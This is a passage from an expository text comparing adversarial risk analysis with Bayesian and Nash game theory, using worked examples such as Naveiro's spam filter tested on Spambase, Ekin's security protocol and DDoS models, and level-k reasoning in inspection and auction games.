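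Let $x'$ be the message she receives, and let $\mathcal X'$ be the set of all messages that a spammer could have turned into $x'$, including $x'$ itself. Let $p_D(x\to x')$ be her probability that a spammer whose original message is $x$ would send $x'$. She blocks the message if

$$P(\text{spam})\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_D(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;\lambda\,P(\text{legitimate})\,P(x'\mid\text{legitimate}).$$

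The left side is the probability that a message is spam and arrives in this form. The right side is the probability that a message is legitimate and arrives in this form, multiplied by $\lambda$, which measures how much worse blocking a legitimate message is than letting spam in.

The model covers only evasion attacks. It assumes that the training data are clean and that nobody alters legitimate mail. Because the training data are clean, the defender can use them to estimate everything except $p_D(x\to x')$ in the usual way. If somebody did alter legitimate mail, the defender would replace $P(x'\mid\text{legitimate})$ with a similar sum over possible originals.

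*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) points out that if the defender knew the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, every $p_D(x\to x')$ would be 0 or 1, and the rule would be the one Dalvi and colleagues used.

This example uses invented numbers to show what changes when the probabilities lie in between. Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and a message arrives containing two of the words the filter looks for, "prize" and "meeting". The spammer can insert at most one word, so the original message contained both words, only "prize", or only "meeting".

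| Possible original | Probability among spam | Chance that he sends "prize" and "meeting" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 0.0100 | 0.5 | 0.00500 |
| "prize" and "meeting" | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 |
| "meeting" only | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that this combination of words has a probability of 0.002 among legitimate mail. An ordinary filter compares $0.4\times 0.0005=0.0002$ with $0.6\times 0.002=0.0012$ and delivers the message. The ARA filter adds up the last column and compares $0.4\times 0.00515=0.00206$ with 0.0012. With $\lambda=1$ it blocks the message, because the message is more likely to be a "prize" email with a harmless word added than a legitimate one. The defender would block it as long as she put the probability that the spammer would add "meeting" above about 0.29. If she considered it twice as bad to lose a legitimate message as to let spam in, she would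 deliver this one.

### The spammer's payoffs and beliefs

To find $p_D(x\to x')$, the defender models the spammer's choice between leaving the message alone and inserting one of the words it lacks. He gains $G$ if the message gets through and loses $H$ if the filter blocks it. The attack $a$ costs him $B_a$, and he thinks the filter will block the result with probability $P_a$. His expected utility is

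$$\Psi_A(a)=(1-P_a)\,e^{\rho(G-B_a)}+P_a\,e^{\rho(-H-B_a)}.$$

The exponential makes him fond of risk, and more so the larger $\rho$ is.

All the quantities in this formula are random, because the defender doesn't know them. Naveiro and colleagues use gamma distributions, which cover only positive numbers, for $G$ and $H$, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.01. The cost of inserting a word and the coefficient $\rho$ are each uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving the message alone has a cost of zero.

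Suppose a spammer with average values thinks the filter will block his original message with probability 0.9. He benefits from inserting a word if it lowers that probability to below about 0.87. Such a word is available for most spam, so he will rarely leave a message unchanged.

The spammer's belief $P_a$ is harder to model than his payoffs, because it depends on how he thinks the filter will treat the altered message, which depends on how he thinks the defender expects him to behave. Naveiro and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead of following this chain of beliefs further. They give $P_a$ a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and centre it on $r_a$, a rough estimate of the defender's own probability that the altered message is spam. To get $r_a$, the defender adds up the probabilities of all the spam that could have led to that message, and divides by the same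 sum plus the probability of legitimate mail in that form. She doesn't weight the possible originals by how likely the spammer is to alter them, because she hasn't worked that out yet.

If the beta distribution has mean $r$ and variance $v$, its two parameters are

$$\delta_1=\left(\frac{1-r}{v}-\frac1r\right)r^2,\qquad \delta_2=\delta_1\left(\frac1r-1\right).$$

The variance expresses how unsure the defender is of the spammer's beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues set it to a fraction $k$ of the largest variance that still gives the distribution a single peak:

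$$v=k\,\min\left\{\frac{r^2(1-r)}{1+r},\;\frac{r(1-r)^2}{2-r}\right\}.$$

For example, if $r$ is 0.8, then $k=0.1$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.05, and $k=0.9$ gives about 0.15. With $k=0.1$, the defender is fairly sure that the spammer estimates his chance of being blocked at between 0.7 and 0.9.

For each message that arrives, the defender then lists the possible originals. For each original, she draws 1,000 sets of the spammer's payoffs and beliefs, finds the spammer's best attack in each draw, and counts how often that attack produces the message she received. This takes a lot of computation even when the spammer can insert at most one word. If an email contains 10 of 54 listed words, it has 11 possible originals, and classifying it requires evaluating the spammer's expected utility about half a million times.

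A finite number of draws can also miss a rare attack. Its estimated probability would then be 0, and the corresponding original would drop out of the sum even if it were common among spam. To prevent this, Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding 1 to the count for every possible attack, so an attack that never comes up in 1,000 draws still gets a probability of roughly 0.001.

### The test on 4,601 emails

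Naveiro and colleagues tested the filter on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. They represented each email only by which of 54 words it contained. They trained on 75% of the collection, let a simulated spammer insert at most one word into each spam message in the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the results for $k=0.1$ when both kinds of error are equally bad.

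| Filter | Accuracy | Share of legitimate mail blocked | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 0.886 | 0.068 | 0.185 |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | 0.761 | 0.068 | 0.500 |
| ARA, under attack | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 |

The figure of 0.068 for naive Bayes comes from the 2018 version of the paper. A revised version and the review by Rios Insua and colleagues both print 0.680, which must be a misplaced decimal point. About 61% of the emails are legitimate, so a filter that blocked 68% of the legitimate ones would have an accuracy below 0.6. With 0.068, the error rates in the table reproduce all the accuracies.

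The ARA filter was more accurate under attack than naive Bayes was without one. Blocking less legitimate mail accounts for about 0.030 of the 0.033 gain, and catching more spam accounts for the rest.

Naveiro and colleagues attribute this to the low cost of inserting a word. Their spammer hardly ever sends a message unaltered, so when an email looks like typical unaltered spam, the ARA filter gives little weight to the possibility that it is. The filter therefore lets through legitimate messages that happen to look like spam. Rios Insua and colleagues mention another possible reason, that allowing for an adversary acts as a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

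A gain from regularisation should hold whatever the spammer does, but a gain from assuming that spammers alter nearly everything depends on their doing so. A spammer who inserted no words would be sending the kind of message that the ARA filter lets through more readily. The accounting above favours the first explanation, since the improvement is concentrated where that explanation predicts.

They repeated the test with payoffs that made blocking a legitimate message worse than missing spam. A correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −2, −5 or −10. As expected, the ARA filter blocked less legitimate mail and missed more spam as the penalty grew.

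A further test allowed the spammer to insert two words and added two collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. Dalvi and colleagues had used Ling-Spam, which comes from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows each filter's accuracy.

| Collection | Naive Bayes, no attack | Naive Bayes, under attack | ARA, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.887 | 0.724 | 0.904 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.721 | 0.534 | 0.824 |
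| Ling-Spam | 0.957 | 0.800 | 0.958 |

On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, inserting two words was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The ARA filter missed about 31% of the spam on Enron-Spam and 6% on Ling-Spam. Naive Bayes still had an accuracy of 0.800 on Ling-Spam, but this is misleading because a filter that catches no spam can score well on a collection of mostly legitimate messages.

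To save time in this test, the ARA filter summed over a random sample of half the possible originals. In the one-word test, sampling half of them lowered its accuracy from 0.919 to 0.905. Sampling a tenth lowered it to 0.841, which is still better than naive Bayes under attack but worse than naive Bayes with no attack.

### When the spammer differs from the forecast

In the main test, the simulated spammer's payoffs and beliefs were set to the means of the defender's distributions, so her forecast was centred on the true values. She also had little uncertainty about his payoffs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 (a variance of 0.01) around a mean of 5. The accuracy of 0.919 therefore shows how well the filter works when the defender has a nearly correct model of the spammer, as in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues.

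Being less certain could only hurt the defender against this spammer. When Naveiro and colleagues raised $k$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the ARA filter blocked more legitimate mail and missed more spam.

A later spam test in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* gives the attacker more information, namely the probabilities that the classifier actually assigns to messages. It also simplifies his payoffs to 1 for a delivered message and 0 for a blocked one, with no penalty for altering a message. He therefore sends whichever version he thinks the filter is least likely to block, and the defender is uncertain only about his beliefs. Even against this attacker, the ARA defence recovered most of the accuracy that four classifiers had lost under attack. But the defender's beta distributions were again centred on the attacker's actual beliefs, with $k=0.1$, so she knew nearly as much about him as he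 did about her filter.

Naveiro and colleagues also compared the ARA filter with its known-payoff counterpart as the attacker departed further from the defender's assumptions. They concluded that the ARA filter was more robust, although the two performed similarly in part of the comparison and the ARA filter did worse where the defender had overstated her uncertainty.

The toy problem has the same pattern. At the assumed cost of 5.5, the medium filter loses 1 more than the lenient one, but it protects the defender if the cost falls below 5.

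In the spam filter, $k$ determines how much of this protection the defender gets. Naveiro and colleagues let her set it according to how well she thinks she knows the spammer. If she sets it close to 0, her forecast of his beliefs shrinks almost to a point, and because Naveiro and colleagues also specify the payoffs narrowly, she is close to playing the game with known payoffs. If she sets it too high, she gives weight to attacks that he has no reason to make, and both of her error rates go up. She can't learn the right value from the training data, because they contain no attacks.

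## What the defender is assumed to know about the attacker

Roughly, game theory assumes common knowledge and ARA does not. Writers in this field usually explain the difference between the two approaches this way, but some games require much less than common knowledge.

### Common knowledge and what each model requires

A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Write $K_D E$ for "the defender knows $E$" and $K_A E$ for "the attacker knows $E$". Then $E$ is common knowledge if every statement in this endless list is true:

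$$K_D E,\quad K_A E,\quad K_D K_A E,\quad K_A K_D E,\quad K_D K_A K_D E,\quad\dots$$

Two people can both know something that is not common knowledge. Suppose the spammer's cost of disguise in the toy problem is 4.5 and the defender has learned this from a leaked price list, but the spammer thinks she still believes it is 5.5. If they choose at the same time, he expects the lenient filter and disguises all his spam. Her best response is the strict filter, which she would never use at the equilibrium if the cost of 4.5 were common knowledge.

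In a Stackelberg game, the attacker sees the filter before he chooses his attack, so it does not matter what he thinks the defender knows. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* that he does not need to know the defender's utilities or probabilities, but she must know his. They still call this the common knowledge assumption, although only the defender needs to know the other's utilities and probabilities.

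In a Nash game, each side must know the other's payoffs to work out its own equilibrium strategy. When the players in the toy game choose simultaneously and the attacker's cost $c$ is between 4 and 5, the defender uses the lenient filter with probability $c-4$, so she must know $c$. The attacker disguises a quarter of his spam, a proportion determined by the defender's losses.

| Model | What the defender needs besides her own payoffs | What the attacker needs besides his own |
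|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg game, defender leads | His utilities and probabilities | Sight of her choice |
| Nash game | His utilities and probabilities | Her utilities and probabilities |
| Bayesian game | A prior over private information, shared with him | The same prior |
| ARA, defender leads | Her own distribution over his utilities and probabilities | Sight of her choice |

If the two sides move simultaneously, ARA also requires the defender to specify what she thinks the attacker expects her to do, which is a harder problem. According to *Insider threat modeling*, a simultaneous game with $n$ players requires $n-1$ distributions under ARA, since it advises only one player, and $n(n-1)$ in a Bayesian game. With five players, that is 4 against 20. The count for ARA is somewhat understated, because each of the four distributions may depend on further distributions for what the other players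 believe.

### The argument against known payoffs

The usual criticism is based on the premise that attackers hide their aims. A defender can examine her own preferences but would need the attacker to reveal his, which Banks and colleagues consider unrealistic in cybersecurity and counterterrorism. The premise is weaker for payoffs that depend on market prices. For example, Ekin and colleagues put the average price of renting a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at €792 a day. An attacker's appetite for risk and his private estimate of his chances have no such price.

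Proponents of the game-theoretic approach can reply that the defender can still estimate the attacker's hidden payoffs. Ekin and colleagues themselves mention leaks, informants and earlier encounters as sources. But the margin of error can be wide, as Brückner and colleagues found with the spammer's cost of alteration.

The other premise is that the equilibrium depends on the payoffs the attacker hides. In the toy problem this is true near some costs and false elsewhere. A defender who thinks $c$ is 9 when it is 6 still correctly chooses the lenient filter. If she thinks it is 5.5 when it is 4.5, the same choice is a serious error. The attacker's secrecy alone therefore implies only that an equilibrium computed from guesses may be wrong, and the defender has to check how close her estimates are to a point where the answer changes. Banks and colleagues, who favour ARA, concede that none of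 the standard criticisms of game theory is decisive.

### Ten security protocols

Ekin and colleagues ran such a check on an invented example. An organisation chooses among ten security protocols, numbered 0 to 9. Protocol 0 costs €0.05 million, and each further level adds €0.05 million. A hacker sees the choice and decides whether to attack. If he succeeds, the organisation loses its whole business, worth €7 million. The table gives the four strongest protocols.

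| Protocol | Cost (€ million) | Chance that an attack succeeds | He attacks if $\rho$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 15% | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 5% | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1% | 2.14 |

The last column follows from the hacker's payoffs. An attack costs him €0.03 million, success brings in €2 million, and failure costs him another €0.5 million. His utility for a net gain of $x$ million is $\exp(\rho x)$, where $\rho$ measures his fondness for risk, as in the model of the spammer. If his chance of success is $q$, he attacks when

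$$q\,e^{1.97\rho}+(1-q)\,e^{-0.53\rho}>1,$$

since staying at home has a utility of 1.

In the version with known payoffs, both sides agree on the chances of success and $\rho$ is 1. The hacker then attacks whenever his chance of success exceeds 6.25%. He would attack under protocols 0 to 7, where his chance is at least 10%, so the defender picks protocol 8, the cheapest one that deters him.

Ekin and colleagues then solved the game 10,000 more times, varying the hacker's judgements. They drew $\rho$ uniformly between 0 and 2, and drew his beliefs about his chances from distributions centred on the original values. Protocol 8 was the best choice in 25% of the draws, protocol 9 in 42%, and protocol 7 in 16%.

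Almost all of this variation comes from $\rho$. With the chances of success held fixed, protocol 8 is best when $\rho$ is between 0.66 and 1.15 (25% of the range), and protocol 9 is best above that (42%). The range is wide, although Ekin and colleagues describe the changes as small perturbations. At one end is a hacker who attacks only if his chance of success is above about 21%, and at the other is one who will attack at 1.3%. Much smaller errors can still change the answer. Nobody can measure an unknown hacker's taste for risk to within 15%, yet protocol 8 stops working if $\rho$ is 15% higher than the defender assumed. It also stops working if the hacker rates his chance against it at 6.3% instead of 5%.

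The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. The next table compares protocols 8 and 9. The defender is risk-averse, with a utility of $-\exp(0.4\times\text{cost})$, so the table's last column gives the certain cost that she would find as bad as facing an attack.

| Protocol | Cost without an attack (€ million) | Average cost under attack | Equally bad certain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.88 |
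| 9 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

If no attack comes, protocol 9 wastes €0.05 million. If the hacker attacks protocol 8 but would not have attacked protocol 9, choosing protocol 8 is as bad for the defender as losing €1.38 million. If she assumes that protocol 9 would attract no attack, it is therefore the better choice when she thinks the chance of an attack under protocol 8 is above about 2.6%. If she thinks an attack is equally likely under either protocol, the threshold is only 3.3%.

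Ekin and colleagues report a maximum regret of 42.5% of the optimal expected utility, where regret is the utility the defender loses by keeping protocol 8 when another was best. Her expected disutility is 2.12 under an attacked protocol 8 and 1.22 under a safe protocol 9. Dividing the loss of 0.90 by 2.12 gives about 42.5%, but dividing it by 1.22 gives 74%.

In the ARA solution, the defender has the same uncertainty about $\rho$ and a beta distribution for each of the hacker's chances. These inputs imply an attack probability of about 0.4 under protocol 8 and 0.04 under protocol 9, far beyond the break-even point, so she chooses protocol 9. She still chooses it when she is much less sure of the hacker's beliefs, with variances more than fifty times as large.

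Gil Espinasa and Parra-Arnau, in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, found a similar pattern for a security agency deciding whether to add an automatic classifier to its manual investigation of people who visit certain websites. The agency was generally more cautious about deploying the classifier under ARA than in the game with common knowledge, though the ARA solution took more computation.

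Uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, however. Suppose the toy defender thinks that $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 6. If she used only the average, 3.5, she would choose the strict filter and lose 6 for certain. If she uses the whole range, the probability of disguise under the medium filter is 0.6, so her expected loss there is $0.4\times3+0.6\times7=5.4$, and she chooses the medium filter. Protocol 9 is the best choice in the security example because extra protection adds little to the defender's losses and a successful attack adds a great deal.

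### Harsanyi's games with private information

Game theory handles unknown payoffs with Bayesian games, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Each player has a type, written $\tau_D$ for the defender and $\tau_A$ for the attacker, which determines the player's utilities and beliefs. Each player knows only their own type. In the toy problem, the spammer's type is his cost $c$, and the defender has only one type because the spammer knows everything about her.

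A strategy in such a game is a rule that assigns an action to every type the player might be. The defender's rule is $d(\tau_D)$ and the attacker's is $a(\tau_A)$. If her type is $\tau_D$, her expected utility is

$$\sum_{\tau_A}\psi_D\big(d(\tau_D),a(\tau_A),\tau_D\big)\,\pi(\tau_A\mid\tau_D),$$

where $\pi$ is a probability distribution over both players' types. A Bayesian equilibrium is a pair of rules under which no type of either player would gain by choosing differently. If $\pi$ puts all its probability on one pair of types, nothing is uncertain and the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

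The players' private information may differ, but $\pi$ itself is common knowledge. Under this common prior assumption, everyone would have given the same probabilities before learning anything private, and everyone knows this. The spammer, for instance, would have to know that the defender considers every cost between 3 and 8 equally likely. Banks and colleagues object that two bidders in a three-person auction may well hold different, private views of what the item is worth to the third. Rios Insua and colleagues find the assumption just as unrealistic in machine learning security. Some versions of Bayesian games have no common prior, but according to *Insider threat modeling* they have not been widely adopted.

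Game theory does not require a defender to know the attacker's payoffs. In a Bayesian game, the defender can be uncertain about them to any degree, as long as the attacker knows exactly what probabilities the defender assigns to them.

### A regression game with an uncertain attacker

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, brought this approach to the prediction games. The defender's weights $w$ and the altered items $\dot x_i$ are as before, and neither side sees the other's choice. The attacker wants the model to predict $z_i$ for item $i$, while the correct value is $y_i$. In the version with squared losses, as Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, set it out, the costs are

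$$\theta_D=\kappa\sum_i(w^\top\dot x_i-y_i)^2+\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad
\theta_A=\sum_i\gamma_i\,(w^\top\dot x_i-z_i)^2+\sum_i\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\kappa$ determines how much the defender cares about accuracy relative to keeping the model's weights $w$ small. Each $\gamma_i$ expresses how much the attacker cares about the prediction for item $i$ relative to the trouble of altering that item. The attacker knows $\gamma$, but the defender has only a prior $q(\gamma)$. At a Bayesian equilibrium, the defender's $w$ minimises her expected cost under $q(\gamma)$, and the attacker's alterations minimise his cost for the actual $\gamma$.

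Solving his problem for a single item shows why the spread of the prior matters and not just its average. His best alteration shrinks the gap between the prediction and his target to

$$w^\top\dot x-z=\frac{w^\top x-z}{1+\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $\lVert w\rVert^2=1$ and $\gamma$ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. An attacker with $\gamma=0$ leaves the whole gap, and one with $\gamma=2$ leaves a third of it, so on average two-thirds of the gap remains. A defender who replaced $\gamma$ with its mean of 1, a value neither attacker has, would expect only half to remain.

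Großhans and colleagues identified conditions under which the game with squared losses has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium. Uniqueness matters here for the same reason as in the Nash prediction games. Guo and colleagues extended the conditions to a wider class of smooth convex costs, which includes the logistic loss common in spam filtering. Großhans and colleagues also compared the equilibrium strategy experimentally with the Nash strategy, a minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression.

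Guo and colleagues also ran a similar spam experiment on Spambase, the collection on which Naveiro and colleagues tested the ARA filter. They trained each model on 500 emails and tested it on 500 others that a simulated attacker had altered. They trained the "Nash" model as if the attacker's weights equalled their prior mean. This model and ridge regression, which does not model the attacker, both did fairly well when the prior variance was small. When it was large, both had much higher errors than the Bayesian model that Guo and colleagues trained with their own solver. The Bayesian model also did better than one trained with the earlier method of Großhans and colleagues, so part of the difference comes from how well the equilibrium is computed.

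The attacker in this test drew his weights from the defender's prior and then played his equilibrium strategy. The results therefore show how much a defender gains by using all of a correct prior instead of only its mean. They don't show what happens when the prior is wrong, and neither does the main ARA spam test.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) apply Bayesian games to classification when the defender does not know the attacker's objective. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, where the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, the defender's equilibrium classifiers are thresholds on the attacker's reward. Roussillon and Loiseau show that a few parameters are still enough to describe the equilibrium classifiers when the objective is uncertain. The defender can therefore train nearly optimal classifiers even when the number of possible inputs is enormous.

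### The same answer when the attacker moves second

Suppose now that the defender moves first in a Bayesian game and the attacker responds. An attacker of type $\tau$ chooses his best response $a^*(d,\tau)$, so her expected utility from $d$ is a sum over types. She can group together all the types that would choose the same attack:

$$\sum_\tau\psi_D\big(d,a^*(d,\tau)\big)\,\pi(\tau)
=\sum_a\psi_D(d,a)\!\!\sum_{\tau:\,a^*(d,\tau)=a}\!\!\pi(\tau)
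=\sum_a\psi_D(d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d).$$

The inner sum is the probability that the attacker's type makes $a$ his best attack, which is how ARA defines $p_D(a\mid d)$. The ARA defender therefore maximises the expression on the right. A random draw of the attacker's utilities and beliefs in ARA is a type in Harsanyi's game, and the distribution $F$ is the prior.

Ekin et al. and Banks et al. both acknowledge that when the attacker moves second, the ARA solution can be read as a Bayesian equilibrium, although the principles behind it are different. In the toy problem, a Bayesian game with costs spread evenly between 3 and 8 gives the same expected losses as the forecast and also selects the medium filter. In the security example, it gives protocol 9.

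The security example is therefore evidence against treating a guess as a known payoff, but not for preferring ARA to a Bayesian game. The objection to the common prior also does not apply here, because the attacker responds to the defence he has seen and never uses the defender's prior. Her best choice is the same whether or not he knows her prior, so a game theorist could drop the assumption that it is shared without changing the solution.

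ARA also allows for attackers who don't calculate, but this doesn't make much difference either. To model a one in four chance that the spammer disguises everything out of habit, the defender in the toy example could use a Bayesian game and assign a prior probability of 1/4 to a spammer with $c=0$, who would disguise his mail under every filter.

### What remains of the difference

Bayesian games and ARA can give different answers when the attacker's choice depends on what he thinks about the defender. It does when they move simultaneously. It can also do so when he sees her choice but she has private information, as in a grey-box attack, because he may treat her choice as a clue to what she knows. In a Bayesian game, he interprets the clue using the common prior. In ARA, she must assign her own probabilities to how he will interpret it, and these may differ from what he would conclude if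 he knew how she really chooses.

When the attacker moves second and the defender has no secrets that matter to him, adversarial risk analysis (ARA) and Bayesian games differ mostly in procedure. A Bayesian game starts with a prior over types, and Banks and colleagues see ARA as a way to construct that prior from a model of the attacker's decision. This is more concrete than asking the defender for a prior over abstract types, but she still needs a basis for every distribution in the model.

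In a larger example from Ekin and colleagues, a company fears that its only competitor will flood its website with traffic to make it unavailable. The company can buy protection against up to 195 gigabits of traffic per second, in steps of 5, and the competitor can attack on up to 30 days. To forecast his choice, the company needs probability distributions for how long he thinks each attack will last, how much traffic he can generate, how quickly lost customers will switch to him, how likely he is to get caught, what that would cost him and how much he likes risk.

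For several of these, Ekin and colleagues took the company's own estimate and widened it. For instance, the company expects an attack to last four hours on average, so they let the competitor's estimate vary between about three and six hours. This is a reasonable starting point if both sides can see the same facts, but it assumes that the competitor's beliefs are centred near the company's.

The company therefore forecasts that he will attack on all 30 days if it buys no protection, and that a 5-gigabit plan will make little difference. At 10 gigabits, the forecast is a mixture of long and short campaigns, because small changes in the assumptions can greatly change his best choice. At 15, the forecast is that he won't attack, so the company buys that plan, which is the cheapest that deters him. But in the model, his botnet produces only about 4 to 7 gigabits per second on average. If he could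 rent one that produced 50, the 15-gigabit plan would not stop him, and the company could not have discovered this by simulating more attackers from the same distributions.

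## Beliefs about the other side's beliefs

An attacker who sees the defence before he acts does not need to guess what it is, but a black-box attacker does. To forecast a black-box attack, the defender must therefore first forecast the attacker's guess. That guess depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, so she must guess that too, and this chain has no obvious end.

### Two levels of the regress

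If neither side sees the other's choice, the attack cannot respond to the defence, so the defender forecasts it with $p_D(a)$ instead of $p_D(a\mid d)$. She still chooses the defence with the highest expected utility under that forecast, but finding $p_D(a)$ is the hard part. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, points out that a defender who moves first solves the same mathematical problem.

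The attacker's problem has the same form. If $p_A(d)$ is his probability that she will choose $d$, his best attack is

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_d\psi_A(d,a)\,p_A(d).$$

She knows neither his expected utilities nor his forecast of her, so she replaces both with random versions, $\Psi_A$ and $P_A$. This gives the first level of the regress:

$$p_D(a)=\Pr\Big[a=\arg\max_x\sum_d\Psi_A(d,x)\,P_A(d)\Big].$$

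She now needs a distribution for $P_A(d)$, which she can get by imagining how he analyses her problem. This is the second level:

$$P_A(d)=\Pr\Big[d=\arg\max_y\sum_a\Psi_D(y,a)\,P_D(a)\Big].$$

Here $\Psi_D$ describes what the defender thinks the attacker believes about her utilities and her view of the outcomes, and $P_D(a)$ describes the forecast she thinks he attributes to her. To find $P_D(a)$, she would need a third level of reasoning.

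Banks and colleagues list three uncertain quantities for one level: the opponent's utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes and his forecast of the decision-maker's choice. Each further level replaces the last forecast with three new quantities, so two levels require five and three levels require seven.

In the toy problem, a spammer who cannot see the filter disguises his mail if

$$5\,p_A(\text{lenient})+4\,p_A(\text{medium})+p_A(\text{strict})>c.$$

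Knowing that $c=4.5$ is not enough for the defender to predict whether the attacker will disguise his mail, because his choice also depends on which filter he expects her to use. If he is sure that she won't use the strict filter, for example, he disguises his mail when he thinks the lenient filter is more likely than the medium one.

Rios Insua and colleagues note that the same regress can arise in a grey-box attack, because the defender must model how the attacker would interpret her choice.

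### Where to stop

Level-k reasoning, which Stahl and Wilson studied in the 1990s, starts from a level-0 player who does not think about the opponent. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on. According to Banks and colleagues, people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. The defender has to decide what a level-0 attacker would do and which level the real attacker reasons at.

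Banks and colleagues find it more natural to continue modelling beliefs about beliefs for as long as the defender has relevant information. When that information runs out, she uses a non-informative distribution, which is meant to favour no possibility over another. In practice, her choice can depend on which possibilities she includes.

Suppose the toy defender knows that $c=4.5$ but has no idea what the spammer expects, so she treats every way of dividing his probability among the three filters as equally likely. He will disguise his mail only if he is nearly certain that she won't use the strict filter, so he does so under only one-sixteenth of the possible divisions. Her expected losses are 2.5 for the lenient filter, 3.25 for the medium one and 6 for the strict one, so she chooses the lenient filter. If she instead assumes that he has ruled out the strict filter but knows nothing else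 about his beliefs, the probability that he disguises his mail rises to one half. Her expected losses become 6, 5 and 6, so she chooses the medium filter.

Another option is to assume that the attacker solves for an equilibrium. The defender guesses what the attacker believes about both sides, computes the equilibrium he would find, and uses his strategy in it as her forecast. She then chooses her best response to that forecast, using her own true payoffs. Banks and colleagues apply this method to a sealed-bid auction. It gives the same bid as the Bayesian equilibrium when there are two bidders, but it can give a different one when there are three or more, because a bidder may expect one rival to bid high while thinking that another rival expects the first to bid low.

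### An inspection example

Suppose a classifier relies on two features, and the defender has time to check only one. The attacker corrupts one feature without knowing which one the defender will check. The defender loses 1 if the corrupted feature is unchecked and nothing otherwise, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

| | He corrupts feature 1 | He corrupts feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
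| She checks feature 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She checks feature 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let a level-0 attacker corrupt feature 1 out of habit. The best responses are then as follows.

| Level | Player | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attacker | Corrupts feature 1 |
| 1 | Defender | Checks feature 1 |
| 2 | Attacker | Corrupts feature 2 |
| 3 | Defender | Checks feature 2 |
| 4 | Attacker | Corrupts feature 1 |
| 5 | Defender | Checks feature 1 |

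The choices repeat every four levels and never converge. If a level-1 defender faces a level-2 attacker, she checks feature 1, he corrupts feature 2, and she loses every time. Reasoning at level 3 would protect her from this attacker, but whatever her level, she always loses to an attacker one level above her.

Reasoning further is not an advantage in itself. A level-4 attacker corrupts feature 1, so a level-1 defender catches him despite reasoning much less. The table also depends on the level-0 attacker's habit. If he corrupted feature 2 instead, every later choice would switch.

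A non-informative distribution does not help the defender here. If she has no idea what the attacker expects, she considers each feature equally likely to be corrupt and expects to lose 0.5 whichever one she checks. If she had a slight reason to think he would corrupt feature 2, enough to raise its probability to 0.55, she would check feature 2 every time. An attacker who knew this would corrupt feature 1. Each side would keep changing its choice in response to the other, except at the equilibrium, where both choose at random with equal odds.

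The defender can also assign probabilities to several levels. Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to be a level-0 player, a level-1 player or someone seeking an equilibrium. This helps most when she has an option that does fairly well against several kinds of attacker. In the toy problem with $c=4.5$ and a level-0 spammer who sends plain mail, the level-k defender alternates between the lenient and strict filters and never uses the medium one. If she thinks levels 0 and 2 are equally likely, the probability of disguise is one half and the medium filter is best. The inspection example has no such compromise unless she randomises.

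A mistake about levels can also cost very little. In one version of the auction by Banks and colleagues, a bidder named Daphne would pay up to $175 for a rare book. She assumes that her rival, Apollo, thinks a bid of $a$ dollars wins with probability $(a/200)^9$. He would then maximise his expected profit by bidding 90% of what the book is worth to him. She gives that value a triangular distribution from $140 to $200 with a peak at $170, so she expects him to bid between $126 and $180. Her best reply is about $156. Banks and colleagues print $161.67, but this gives a lower expected profit under the same assumptions.

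Now suppose she reasons one level lower and assumes he bids a random fraction of his value, where the fraction is below $p$ with probability $p^9$. She would then bid about $153. If he actually calculates as in the first version, the mistake costs her about 40 cents of an expected profit of $11.50. Her best bid depends only slightly on how she thinks he reasons, while in the inspection example a small change in her belief can reverse her choice.

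### Can rationality supply the forecast?

Researchers disagree about whether a player is free to choose her own probabilities for what a rational opponent will do, and this disagreement underlies these methods. Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should assign a subjective probability to the opponent's act, as she would to any other uncertain event. On this view, it matters little whether a game has two players or many, or whether their interests are exactly opposed. It matters more whether they play once or repeatedly, presumably because repetition gives the player evidence about her opponent.

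Kadane and Larkey did not think game theory could supply the probabilities. *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) quotes their suggestion that theorists look to cognitive psychology to predict how people decide.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that they were ignoring important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Solution concepts such as the Nash equilibrium are meant to work out what this mutual expectation implies. He thought such concepts could help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubted that their opponents were completely rational.

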